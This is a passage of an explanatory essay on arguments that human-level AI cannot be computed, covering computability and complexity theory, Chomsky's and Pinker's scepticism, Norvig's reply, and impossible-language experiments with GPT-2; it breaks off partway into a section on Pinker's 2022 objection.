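# Arguments that human-level artificial intelligence cannot be computed, and the replies to them

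## What it would mean for human-level AI to be out of reach

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one. Some scholars believe they will fail, either because such a machine is impossible or because it is so far off that nobody needs to plan for it. These sceptics include the linguist Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Roger Penrose. Their arguments variously rest on mathematical logic, the theory of computation, the physics of complex systems, or simply a lack of evidence. They do not all deny the same thing, so a reply that refutes one argument may not refute the others.

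### Ability and understanding

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but immediately sets it aside, because relying on the ordinary meanings of the words would mean settling it by opinion poll. Turing replaced it with a behavioural test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation.

Most definitions of AGI follow him in looking at what a machine can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires it to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and adapts psychological tests designed for people. It excludes physical skills. GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, earned full marks in mathematics and in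 reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories, and scored 57% overall. Because the definition demands breadth, a machine can be better than most people at mathematics and still fall short of AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether it is enough for a machine to perform when prompted. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so an educated adult is too narrow a target. It also rejects a rival definition, which requires a wide range of tasks at or above human level, arguing that nobody could build such a system with finite resources. The choice of definition can therefore decide in advance whether such AI is possible. The relevant standard here is human ability, and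 a proof that no machine can do everything would not rule out a machine that does what people do.

Whether a machine understands anything, or is conscious, is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce correct answers in Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Someone could accept that conclusion and still expect AGI within a few years.

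### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a method that a person or machine can carry out mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: it has finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in finitely many steps if followed without error; a human being could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets these conditions, as does the truth-table test in logic, which checks whether a formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its parts.

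In 1936 Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a four-state machine that adds two numbers. It represents a number *n* by a row of *n* + 1 1s, so 3 + 4 appears on the tape as four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, then goes back and erases another 1. Eight 1s remain, which represent 7. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other Turing machine from its tape and carries them out. Nearly every modern computer is a physical version of this universal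 machine.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine can work out the answer in a finite number of steps. Turing machines have unlimited tape and no time limit, so no digital computer can solve a problem that they can't. But even a computable problem may be impossible to solve in practice, because the calculation may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

A counting argument shows that uncomputable things must exist. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers cannot all be listed this way. Some real numbers therefore have decimal expansions that no program can print.

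The corresponding word for yes-or-no problems is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. A program may still answer an undecidable problem correctly on a great many inputs, perhaps on all those that anyone cares about.

### Hard in general, easy in most cases

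A computable problem may still take too long to solve in practice. A truth table for a formula with 10 variables has 1,024 rows. With 100 variables it has more than 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube, and intractable if every algorithm needs longer. By convention, they judge an algorithm on its worst case, meaning the hardest inputs the problem allows.

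A small scheduling problem in *The Easiest Hard Problem* (Hayes, 2002) shows how much harder the worst case can be than the usual one. A computer must divide a list of jobs of known length between two processors so that both finish at the same time. If ten jobs take 2, 10, 3, 8, 5, 7, 9, 5, 3 and 2 minutes, a simple rule finds an even split by assigning the jobs from longest to shortest, each to whichever processor has less to do. One processor gets 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2, and the other gets 9, 8, 5, 3 and 2, which is 27 minutes each. There are 22 other even splits. Hayes counted every possible list of ten whole numbers from 1 to 10 and found that more than 99% have at least one even split.

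Suppose the jobs instead take 771, 121, 281, 854, 885, 734, 486, 1003, 83 and 62 minutes. The only even split puts 771, 281, 854 and 734 on one side and the rest on the other, with 2,640 minutes each, and the simple rule misses it. The only sure way to find it is to try the combinations, whose number doubles with every job added. Hayes estimates that the search would take several lifetimes for 100 jobs with lengths of up to 2<sup>100</sup>.

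This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check (Mole, 2025, *Computational Complexity*). Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though Mole describes this as unproved.

The same problem can therefore be trivial for one list of jobs and hopeless for another at a larger scale. Mertens (2003), in *The Easiest Hard Problem*, an article that shares its title with Hayes's, shows that the difficulty depends on how the number of binary digits in a typical job length compares with the number of jobs. Even splits are abundant when there are clearly fewer digits than jobs, and they almost never exist when there are more. Mertens ran a search program on random 20-digit binary numbers and found that the work grew steeply up to about 23 jobs and then shrank. Beyond 80 jobs, the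 program found a perfect split on its first attempt.

The simple rule misses the ideal only slightly on the second list. It gives the processors 2,624 and 2,656 minutes of work, so the batch finishes 16 minutes (0.6%) later than the ideal. Anyone running a computer centre would accept that delay. The problem is hard only if the answer must be perfect for every possible list.

Worst cases can still matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, worst-case difficulty is often the more reliable measure, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions about the inputs. Cryptographers, for instance, want hard inputs. Mole points out that researchers know rather little about how often hard cases arise in the problems of ordinary human life. Both those who argue that intelligence is intractable and those who reply that the typical case is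 easy need to explain which inputs an intelligent being has to handle.

### The Church-Turing thesis

Both sides of the dispute appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, and both have treated it as a broader claim than it is. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church arrived at it separately in the mid-1930s. Their definitions of calculability looked very different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which is one reason logicians trust the thesis. It is not a theorem, however, and Turing held that all the arguments for it were ultimately appeals to intuition.

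In Turing's 1936 paper, "computer" meant a person, a clerk doing sums by rote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the Church-Turing thesis covers what such a clerk can do. It does not rule out a machine that could do more. For example, an imaginary machine that took half as long over each step as over the one before would get through infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could solve the halting problem. The thesis does not settle whether physics permits such a machine.

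The thesis also doesn't imply that a computer could reproduce a brain. A brain may or may not work by following the kind of rules a clerk could follow, so a defender of AI who wants to show that the brain is computable needs something stronger, such as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which concerns all finite physical systems. Concluding from the thesis alone that the mind is computable is what the philosopher Jack Copeland calls the Church-Turing fallacy. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* shows how easy the mistake is to make. It is a blog post by a contributor to an encyclopedia of the philosophy of science who was astonished to find the fallacy in their own entry on artificial intelligence. Some writers, including Mole, add to the confusion by using "Church-Turing thesis" to mean the claim about physical systems.

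### Four claims

With these terms in place, "AGI is out of reach" can mean at least four things.

- No algorithm could do it. The philosopher John Lucas and Penrose argue this from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Other arguments of this type start from undecidable problems, or from mathematical ideals of intelligence that no computer can calculate. If any of them is right, faster computers will make no difference.
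- An algorithm exists, but running it or finding it would take too long. The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data is about finding it. Faster computers are of little help here: where each extra job doubles the search, a machine of twice the speed can manage one more job.
- Nobody could obtain the model or the hardware. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no one can write down an adequate mathematical model of a system like the brain. Arguments about energy and chips also make this claim.
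- It is possible, but very far off. Chomsky's point that there is no theory of intelligence to program belongs here, as does Pinker's that an imagined future is not evidence.

A working AGI would refute all four claims. Without one, each claim needs its own answer. For example, the argument that a brain can be computed is a reply only to the claim that no algorithm could produce human-level intelligence. Even if that argument is sound, the computation might take 40 trillion years or depend on brain measurements that nobody knows how to make.

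### A test for arguments from limits

Many of the sceptical arguments begin with something that no machine can do, or that none can do in a reasonable time, and conclude that no machine can equal a human being. That conclusion needs two more premises: that humans do not have the same limit, and that nothing with that limit could have human-level intelligence.

No known method quickly finds the perfect split for every list in the scheduling problem. This does not put human-level AI out of reach, because people cannot do it either, and nobody would think a manager unintelligent for accepting a delay of 0.6%. In other cases only one of these two replies applies. Most people can ride a bicycle and a computer without a body cannot, but this is no obstacle to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because they leave out physical skills.

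The test does not apply to Chomsky and Pinker insofar as they claim only that human-level AI is distant or that evidence is lacking, not that machines are limited. Arguments from logic have the most difficulty meeting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing's proofs that certain things are uncomputable were about human beings calculating by rule. A person working by rote is therefore under the same restriction as a Turing machine. A sceptic who relies on these proofs has to show that people also do something that no rulebook could capture, and that they do it reliably. Arguments from intractable problems face a similar difficulty. Mole observes that people cope with many NP-hard tasks "competently but fallibly", and a machine that coped in the same way, mistakes included, would have matched them.

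## Chomsky: no theory of intelligence to program

Noam Chomsky's main objection to the prospect of human-level AI is that nobody knows what to program. In an interview with Nikola Danaylov, quoted in *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013), he said that a program is a theory written in a notation that a machine can execute. He argued that people should therefore judge a program as they would any other theory, by whether it gives "insight and understanding", and he thought that existing programs gave neither. He said that an intelligent machine would need a theory of being smart, and that "we're eons away from doing that."

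### From "a program is a theory" to "eons away"

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every program is a theory of the task it carries out.
2. A theory is only as good as the insight it gives.
3. A program with general intelligence would have to be a good theory of intelligence.
4. No such theory exists, and researchers are nowhere near one.
5. So human-level AI is very far off.

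Step 3 is the weak step because "theory" can mean two things. In a loose sense, any program is a theory, since it specifies exactly how to get from an input to an output. An intelligent program would then be a theory of intelligence even if nobody could understand it, and step 4 would mean only that nobody has written such a program yet. In a stricter sense, a theory has to make its subject intelligible to people. Nobody has a theory of intelligence in that sense, but a machine may not need one to be intelligent.

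Machine learning separates these two senses. Engineers write a procedure for learning, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program does its task well. The result is a complete specification, but its makers can't read it as an explanation. Chomsky could fairly reply that they have learned little about intelligence by building it, but it doesn't follow that the program will fail.

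Chomsky's own favourite example raises the same problem for him. AlterNet's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover* reports him saying it was obvious by 1950 that a program could one day beat a chess grandmaster. He said this could be done by having a hundred grandmasters spend years working out what to do in every sort of position. The result would be good for IBM, he said, but of "no intellectual interest". So he accepts that a machine can outplay the best human players without a theory of how they think. He doubts that this would work for the creative things every four-year-old does, where he thinks nobody has any idea how to begin. The disagreement is therefore about whether a machine could also have general intelligence without such a theory, and the claim that programs are theories doesn't settle it.

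Even if every step were sound, the argument would not show that machines cannot be intelligent, because it concerns only what people understand at a given time, which can change. Chomsky also does not deny that the mind computes. In an interview for The Atlantic, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), he described the brain, when it does arithmetic, as "a controlling unit of some kind of Turing machine". He added that there may be reasons to assume that cognition is computational, but not that all of biology is.

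Chomsky also complained, according to AlterNet, that work on the Turing test overlooks a brief sentence in Turing's paper, which he paraphrased as saying that the question whether machines think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing made the remark while replacing the question with a behavioural test, and Chomsky uses it to dismiss the contests that grew out of that test. But if the question is meaningless, so are the answers "machines can think" and "machines cannot think", and Chomsky cannot consistently assert either. That leaves his complaint about forecasts. He said he had been hearing for 60 years that computers would do one thing or another within six months.

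### Norvig: systems that work before anyone can explain them

In 2011, at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of statistical models of language, which are fitted to data instead of built from rules written by a linguist. Chomsky answered that there had been some successes and many failures, and that the field had adopted a notion of success new to science, which he called "approximating unanalyzed data".

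Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied to Chomsky in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He agrees that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he observes that science and engineering develop together, and he counts a working system as "evidence (but not proof)" that the model behind it is on the right track. He also cites his own career. He spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules, then switched to probabilities. He saw his colleagues make the same switch and nobody go the other way. If a program needed an explicit theory to work, the programs built on explicit grammatical rules should have been the ones that worked.

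Norvig also revisits Chomsky's earlier claims about what statistical models could not do. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although no English speaker had come across either. He took this as a problem for models that rely on how often words have occurred together. Norvig reports that in 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a fairly simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it rated the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the other. In case the newspapers had quoted Chomsky's sentence, Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books published from 1800 to 1954, and the ratio was still about 10,000.

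He accepts another of Chomsky's objections, which concerns sentences such as "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment" and "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". If a model uses only a fixed number of preceding words, then with enough "evers" that span no longer includes "I" or "She", and the model has no basis for choosing between "fiddle" and "fiddles". The proof is valid, but it applies only to probabilistic models with a fixed memory, and researchers had long since built other kinds. People often repeat arguments about what a machine can't do as if they covered every design, when they establish a limit for only one.

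Norvig concedes more on insight. The spelling rule "I before E except after C" is short and easy to remember. He checked it against a trillion words of text and found that it gives the right order 75% of the time, while "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. A table of letter sequences would be far more accurate than either rule but would give no insight into spelling. Norvig thinks researchers can still learn from an opaque model by studying where it succeeds and fails and how it improves with more data. He also points to the ideal gas law, a statistical account that predicts and explains the behavior of gases without tracking individual molecules.

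The essay weakens the assumption that theory has to come first. But it is about the science of language, and it doesn't show that statistical methods will lead to general intelligence.

### Chomsky's answer: success at a task is not science

A year later Chomsky gave Katz his fullest answer. He imagined someone abolishing the physics department and doing physics the "right" way, by filming what happens outside the window, feeding endless hours of video to the biggest computer available, and using it to calculate what usually happens next. The computer would predict the scene outside better than physicists could, but nobody would have discovered a law of motion, because physicists find those by thinking about idealised cases such as frictionless planes. Likewise, he said, a model with more data and better statistics can approximate The Wall Street Journal's archives ever more closely, "but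 you learn nothing about the language".

Chomsky distinguishes two ideas of success, and in his view only one has been science since Galileo. He applies that standard to biologists as well. He noted that researchers know the complete wiring of a worm with about 300 nerve cells and still can't predict what the worm will do. He suggested that they may be looking in the wrong place. He thinks the study of the mind is at a "pre-Galilean" stage, in which people don't yet know what to look for.

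Chomsky's view is defensible as a claim about science, and Norvig's evidence doesn't refute it, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect AGI to be distant. In his own physics example, the computer predicts better than physicists do. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by what a machine can do, so a machine that did everything an educated adult can do would qualify even if it added nothing to psychology. Chomsky's account of engineering also suggests that people can build things before they have a theory of them. He told Katz that MIT's physics and mathematics departments mostly taught engineers useful tricks in the 1950s, and that basic science became much use to engineers only afterwards, for the first time in history. Engineers before then must have been building things that worked without it.

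Chomsky has not denied that statistical programs are useful. Kahn (2022), in *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don’t assume it will lead to AGI*, reports a conference interview in which Chomsky compared language models to snowplows. He did not object to using a snowplow to clear the streets, but he thought there was little to learn from studying one scientifically.

### The claim of March 2023

Chomsky went further after the release of ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) discuss the day when machines will surpass human minds in insight and creativity as well as in speed. They write that "that day may come, but its dawn is not yet breaking," and that it "cannot" come if programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field. Their claim of impossibility is conditional and concerns a single method. News coverage tended to obscure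 the condition. Bove (2023), in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*, wrote that the limitation might be an insurmountable obstacle for AI in general.

Chomsky and colleagues argue that intelligence consists of explaining things, which requires ruling out possibilities. Someone who lets go of an apple can describe what happens ("the apple falls") or predict it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity. They hold that machine learning only describes and predicts, and that a system which can learn equally well that the earth is flat and that it is round cannot rule anything out.

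They make the same point about language. In Chomsky's theory of universal grammar, human beings are born with constraints on what a language can be like. These constraints explain why a child can pick up a grammar so quickly from so little speech, and they also prevent the child from learning some conceivable languages. According to the essay, language models have no such constraints and so "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

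Most of the essay is hard to test, but anyone with a computer can test this claim by inventing a language that no child would acquire and training a model on it.

### How to build an impossible language

The usual method is to alter every sentence in a large body of ordinary text by a fixed rule. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, built a family of languages from English this way. One of them, WordHop, moves the ending of the verb, such as the "s" of "cleans" in "He cleans his very messy bookshelf."

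1. Strip the ending from the verb, which leaves "clean", and keep the ending as a separate marker, S for singular (or P for plural).
2. Count four words to the right of the verb: "his", "very", "messy", "bookshelf".
3. Put the marker there. The result is "He clean his very messy bookshelf S."

A control language puts the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." This is English with the verb ending written separately.

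The WordHop rule is simple, but linguists call it impossible because it relies on counting. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains the point with English questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", so a learner might guess that the third word moves to the front. But the same rule would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" Moving the first "will" fails for "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", and moving the last one fails for "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". The "will" that moves is always the one in the main clause, wherever it falls in the sentence, and a speaker has to group the words into phrases to find it. Hunter writes that rules that depend on phrases are everywhere in human languages, while a pattern that can be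 described only by counting is unheard of.

An "impossible" language here is one that children would not acquire as a mother tongue, although an adult might work it out. Chomsky told Katz about experiments in which people learned an invented language that negates a sentence by doing something to its third word. They apparently did so without activating the brain's usual language areas, as if they were solving a puzzle. Direct proof is not available because raising children on only an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) remark in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*.

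Other invented languages in these experiments are much further from English. Some reverse the word order of every sentence, either entirely or from a random point onwards. Others shuffle the words at random or by a fixed scheme that depends on the length of the sentence.

### What the first experiments found

Researchers train one copy of a model on normal text and another on the altered text, then compare how well each predicts new sentences of the kind it was trained on. They usually measure this with perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is equal to that of a choice among 50 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

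Comparing how well a model learns English and an altered version of English can reveal the model's biases only if the alteration preserves information. Writing a sentence backwards does, since anyone can reverse it again. A perfect predictor with unlimited training would therefore reach the same perplexity on backwards English as on English. If a real model does worse on the backwards version, the cause must be its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning method favour some patterns over others. Shuffling each sentence at random permanently destroys information, so every learner will do worse on the result, whatever its biases.

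The 2023 essay linked its claim to a single experiment, which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers published in 2020. They trained recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, on unnatural languages that included reversed sentences and randomised vocabularies. According to Kallini and colleagues, the networks still learned to match verbs to their subjects in number with high accuracy. This supported Chomsky, but only for recurrent networks, which ChatGPT doesn't use.

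Kallini and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small, an early and modest relative of the models behind ChatGPT, on each language and tested them on 10,000 sentences. Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. The copies trained on English reached lower perplexities sooner. Random shuffles gave the worst results, followed by shuffles that depended on sentence length. In a second experiment, on the counting languages, models trained on the control language reacted more strongly to a misplaced marker. In a third, the researchers examined the networks' internal workings and found that the models had developed orderly, modular ways of handling the counting rules, which suggests that they did learn the rules, but less readily. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the results strongly challenge the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally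 easily.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, make two strong criticisms of the study. First, they argue that the hardest languages were hard for uninteresting reasons. The random shuffle had no structure to learn, and the length-dependent shuffle amounted to a different random language for each sentence length, which made it harder to learn than a single language. Second, the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Bowers and Mitchell give this result more weight than the failures. They argue that failures prove little because any learner must be bad at something, but that one easily learned impossible language is enough to show that the model is not a human-like learner.

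Hunter argues that a model might do worse on WordHop either because of the counting or simply because the marker is farther from the verb. The control language keeps the marker next to the verb, while WordHop puts it four words away, so comparing the two cannot show which explanation is right. Human languages have many links between distant words, but none that depend on counting. Hunter therefore suggests comparing WordHop with a language that places the marker at the end of the verb's object, wherever that may be. "He cleans the bookshelf with glee" becomes "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" in WordHop and "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" in the proposed language, which a human-like learner should find easier. Hunter admits that building this language would be awkward, because somebody has to decide where the object ends in every sentence. More than a year later, Kallini and Potts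 still listed the comparison as an open question.

### More languages, and opposite results

Because English might be a special case, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families. They used translations of the same sentences, so the content was the same in every language. The English portion was about 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years of learning to speak. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real language had lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every point they measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words in pairs gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the gap between the real language and some altered versions faded as training went on.

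Yang and colleagues then ran a harder test and found that some real languages were harder than some impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier given only the perplexities separated real languages from impossible ones with a score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

Yang and colleagues also tested orders of words within a noun phrase that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." These had no higher perplexity than orders that do occur. Every reordered version had lower perplexity than the natural text, even one that only applied the language's usual order without exceptions. They suspect that strict regularity alone lowers perplexity by making text more predictable. A second test measured whether a model rated a sentence higher in the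 word order it was trained on than in the other order. Models trained on natural text did better on this test than those trained on the unattested orders. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has some human-like biases, though weaker than those of people.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used the same general method and reached the opposite conclusion. They took Wikipedia text in nine languages and altered each language in six ways, which gave 54 pairs of a possible and an impossible language. The possible language had the lower average perplexity in 28 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but complete reversal did so in only two, as did swapping the first and third words of each sentence. Perplexity varied far more between languages than between a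 language and its altered versions.

That tally of 28 gives a barely visible difference the same weight as a large one, and it includes the swap of the first and third words, which leaves most of a sentence unchanged. A defender of Chomsky can answer that human grammar excludes any rule about the third word, so a human-like learner ought to resist such a rule however little text it affects.

The results conflict most on reversed English. Ziv and colleagues found that GPT-2 did slightly better on it than on normal English. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained the same type of model and found reversed English the hardest of their conditions, with prediction errors up to 2.25 times as large as on normal text. They also tested a rule that places a negation according to whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. This rule made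 learning clearly harder on a small set of simple sentences but hardly at all on a larger collection of real text. With a recurrent network, all three conditions gave almost the same results. The type of network may therefore explain why Mitchell and Bowers saw so little effect in 2020. But Wang and Ma trained each model only once per condition, so chance could account for some of their results.

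The model's design can't explain why two teams disagree about the same alteration, since both used GPT-2. Ziv and colleagues list several technical differences between their study and the earlier ones, including how they split text into units, how much text they used and how they adjusted the learning rate at the start of training. They admit that these choices could have changed the results. They also argue that a measure which reverses with the settings is a poor guide to which languages a model is naturally suited to learning, and they seem to be right. Chomsky and colleagues' claim of "equal facility" is too strong as worded, because GPT-2 has more difficulty learning heavily scrambled languages. The evidence does not yet settle whether the claim holds for reversal and for rules based on counting, which are the more telling cases.

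In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) question whether probability measures grammar. They used eight models trained by other groups, most of them far larger than GPT-2 small, to compare normal sentences with three kinds of faulty ones. For example, they changed the ending of "John was craving a glass of cold water" to "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd) and "cold laptops" (nonsensical). If probability tracked grammar, the models should have given the ungrammatical sentences the lowest probability. Instead, the models consistently gave the nonsensical sentences a lower probability, and the odd ones about the same. A low probability can therefore reflect either bad grammar or an unlikely meaning. The study doesn't test how easily a model learns a whole language, but it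 gives another reason not to infer grammatical knowledge directly from a model's probabilities.

### Resembling a human learner

If further experiments showed that language models consistently learn possible languages more easily than impossible ones, linguists would have evidence that a general learning method can produce some of the preferences that Chomsky attributes to an inborn grammar. Ziv and colleagues say that such a result would count against the hypothesis of strong innate biases. If the experiments showed otherwise, language models would be poor stand-ins for children, and this challenge to universal grammar would fail. Kallini and Potts want to use such mismatches to build better stand-ins, for example by limiting a model's near-perfect memory for long stretches of text, which might push it towards the short-range links that human languages favour.

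None of this bears directly on whether AGI is possible. Most arguments against AGI concern a limit that machines have and people do not, but the complaint here is that machines can learn languages that people cannot. A model that learns backwards English as well as English has still learned English, so the extra ability does not stop it from matching what people do.

The missing constraints could matter indirectly, by increasing the amount of data a machine needs. Bowers and Mitchell note that language models require many orders of magnitude more text than a child hears, and they attribute this to the models' lack of human-like biases. Needing so much data makes the models expensive to train, and it would be a serious obstacle wherever examples are scarce. But this is a separate argument about learning from limited data, and experiments on impossible languages don't measure how widely it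 applies. The essay's larger claim, that a system without inborn limits cannot explain anything, also needs its own test, in which a machine has to explain things. The language experiments can show how closely a model resembles a human learner, but a machine could match human abilities without learning as humans do.

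## Pinker: an imagined future is not evidence

Steven Pinker, who asked Chomsky the question about statistical models at MIT, shares Chomsky's impatience with forecasts of intelligent machines. In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked scientists and technologists when they expected the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Pinker answered "Never, ever." In his accompanying comment, part of IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he wrote that being able to visualize a future is "not evidence that it is likely or even possible". His examples were domed cities, underwater cities, mile-high buildings, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which were staples of futuristic fantasy in his childhood and had never arrived. He wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems", so he didn't expect faster computers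 to help.

### What Pinker ruled out

The magazine described the singularity as a chain of events in which engineers build a computer with greater-than-human intelligence, that computer designs a smarter one, and soon each generation follows the last within weeks or days. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who launched the idea in 1993, wrote in the same issue that he would still be surprised if this had not happened by 2030.

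Predicting AGI is a much weaker claim than predicting a singularity, since a machine could match an educated adult at every mental task without setting off a singularity. Two other contributors treated the claims separately. Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the handheld computer company Palm, also said the singularity would never happen, because exponential growth uses up exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected AGI to emerge gradually, and probably not before 2030. Pinker's "never" therefore doesn't show what he thought about AGI.

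Pinker took up that question seven years later in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He endorses the computational theory of mind, on which beliefs are a kind of information and thinking is a kind of computation. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, he concludes that a manufactured information processor "could, in principle, duplicate and exceed the powers of the human mind". But he thinks people will probably never have a strong enough technological and economic motive to build one. The inventors of the car did not have to duplicate the horse, he writes, and a device that drives a car or predicts epidemics does not need to know how to attract a mate.

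That was partly a forecast about money, and it has turned out to be wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who studied under Pinker, complains in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* that "the entire world is invested in scaling", which means making models and their training data ever larger. Marcus doubts that this will produce AGI, but the investment shows that the motive Pinker expected never to see now exists.

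### How far imagining a technology moves the odds

Some arithmetic shows how much Pinker's 2008 principle can do. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. We account for new evidence by multiplying the odds by how often such evidence turns up when the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false.

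Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate technologies are feasible, and that popular visions of the future featured 18 of the feasible ones (90%) and 64 of the 80 infeasible ones (80%). The ratio of these rates is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. Learning that people imagined a technology then raises its odds of being feasible from 1 to 4 to 1.125 to 4, and the probability from 20% to about 22%. Counting gives the same answer, because 18 of the 82 imagined technologies are feasible. If people imagined feasible and infeasible technologies at the same rate, the probability would stay at 20%.

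So Pinker is right that "I can picture it" is a bad argument for AGI. The same calculation shows that being able to picture AGI doesn't support the claim that it will never be built. To bring the probability down from 20% to 1 in 10,000, infeasible technologies would have to appear in people's fantasies about 2,500 times as often as feasible ones. The ratio is nowhere near that high, since people imagined flying machines, submarines and trips to the moon long before anyone built them.

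Pinker's list of disappointments doesn't help much either, because he chose it from the failures, and a list of successes would be just as easy to draw up. Domed cities and atomic cars are physically possible, but nobody wanted one enough to pay for it, and that explanation doesn't apply to AGI. The 20% is only an illustration. People who disagree about AGI start from very different numbers, and they need evidence other than anyone's imagination to bring them closer.

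### Failed forecasts and failed denials

AI has a long record of missed target dates. Markoff (2016), writing in The New York Times, recalls that in 1958 the same newspaper reported a US Navy plan to build a "thinking machine" using the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks. The plan was to build it in about a year for about $100,000. In 2015 Pinker wrote that human-level AI was "the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been".

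Denials have also been wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed as "moonshine" the hope of getting power from the transformation of atoms. Nine years later a team in Chicago had a nuclear reactor running. Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, since firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. But he did not foresee the chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits causes others to split. His denial held only for the known method, much as Chomsky's proof about "ever, ever" held only for models with a fixed memory.

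Pinker wrote in 2015 that experts have "comically dismissed" advances that soon happened, but that this "cuts both ways", because experts have also announced advances that never came. So neither kind of anecdote can establish much. A fair count would need all the forecasts and denials people made about a technology, but collections of famous blunders leave out the ones nobody remembers.

### Gadgets or general intelligence

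In 2022 Pinker made a more ambitious objection, that "general intelligence" is not a meaningful goal. He made it in an essay for the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. In an earlier post, *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson had accepted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but thought it less likely than people commonly supposed.

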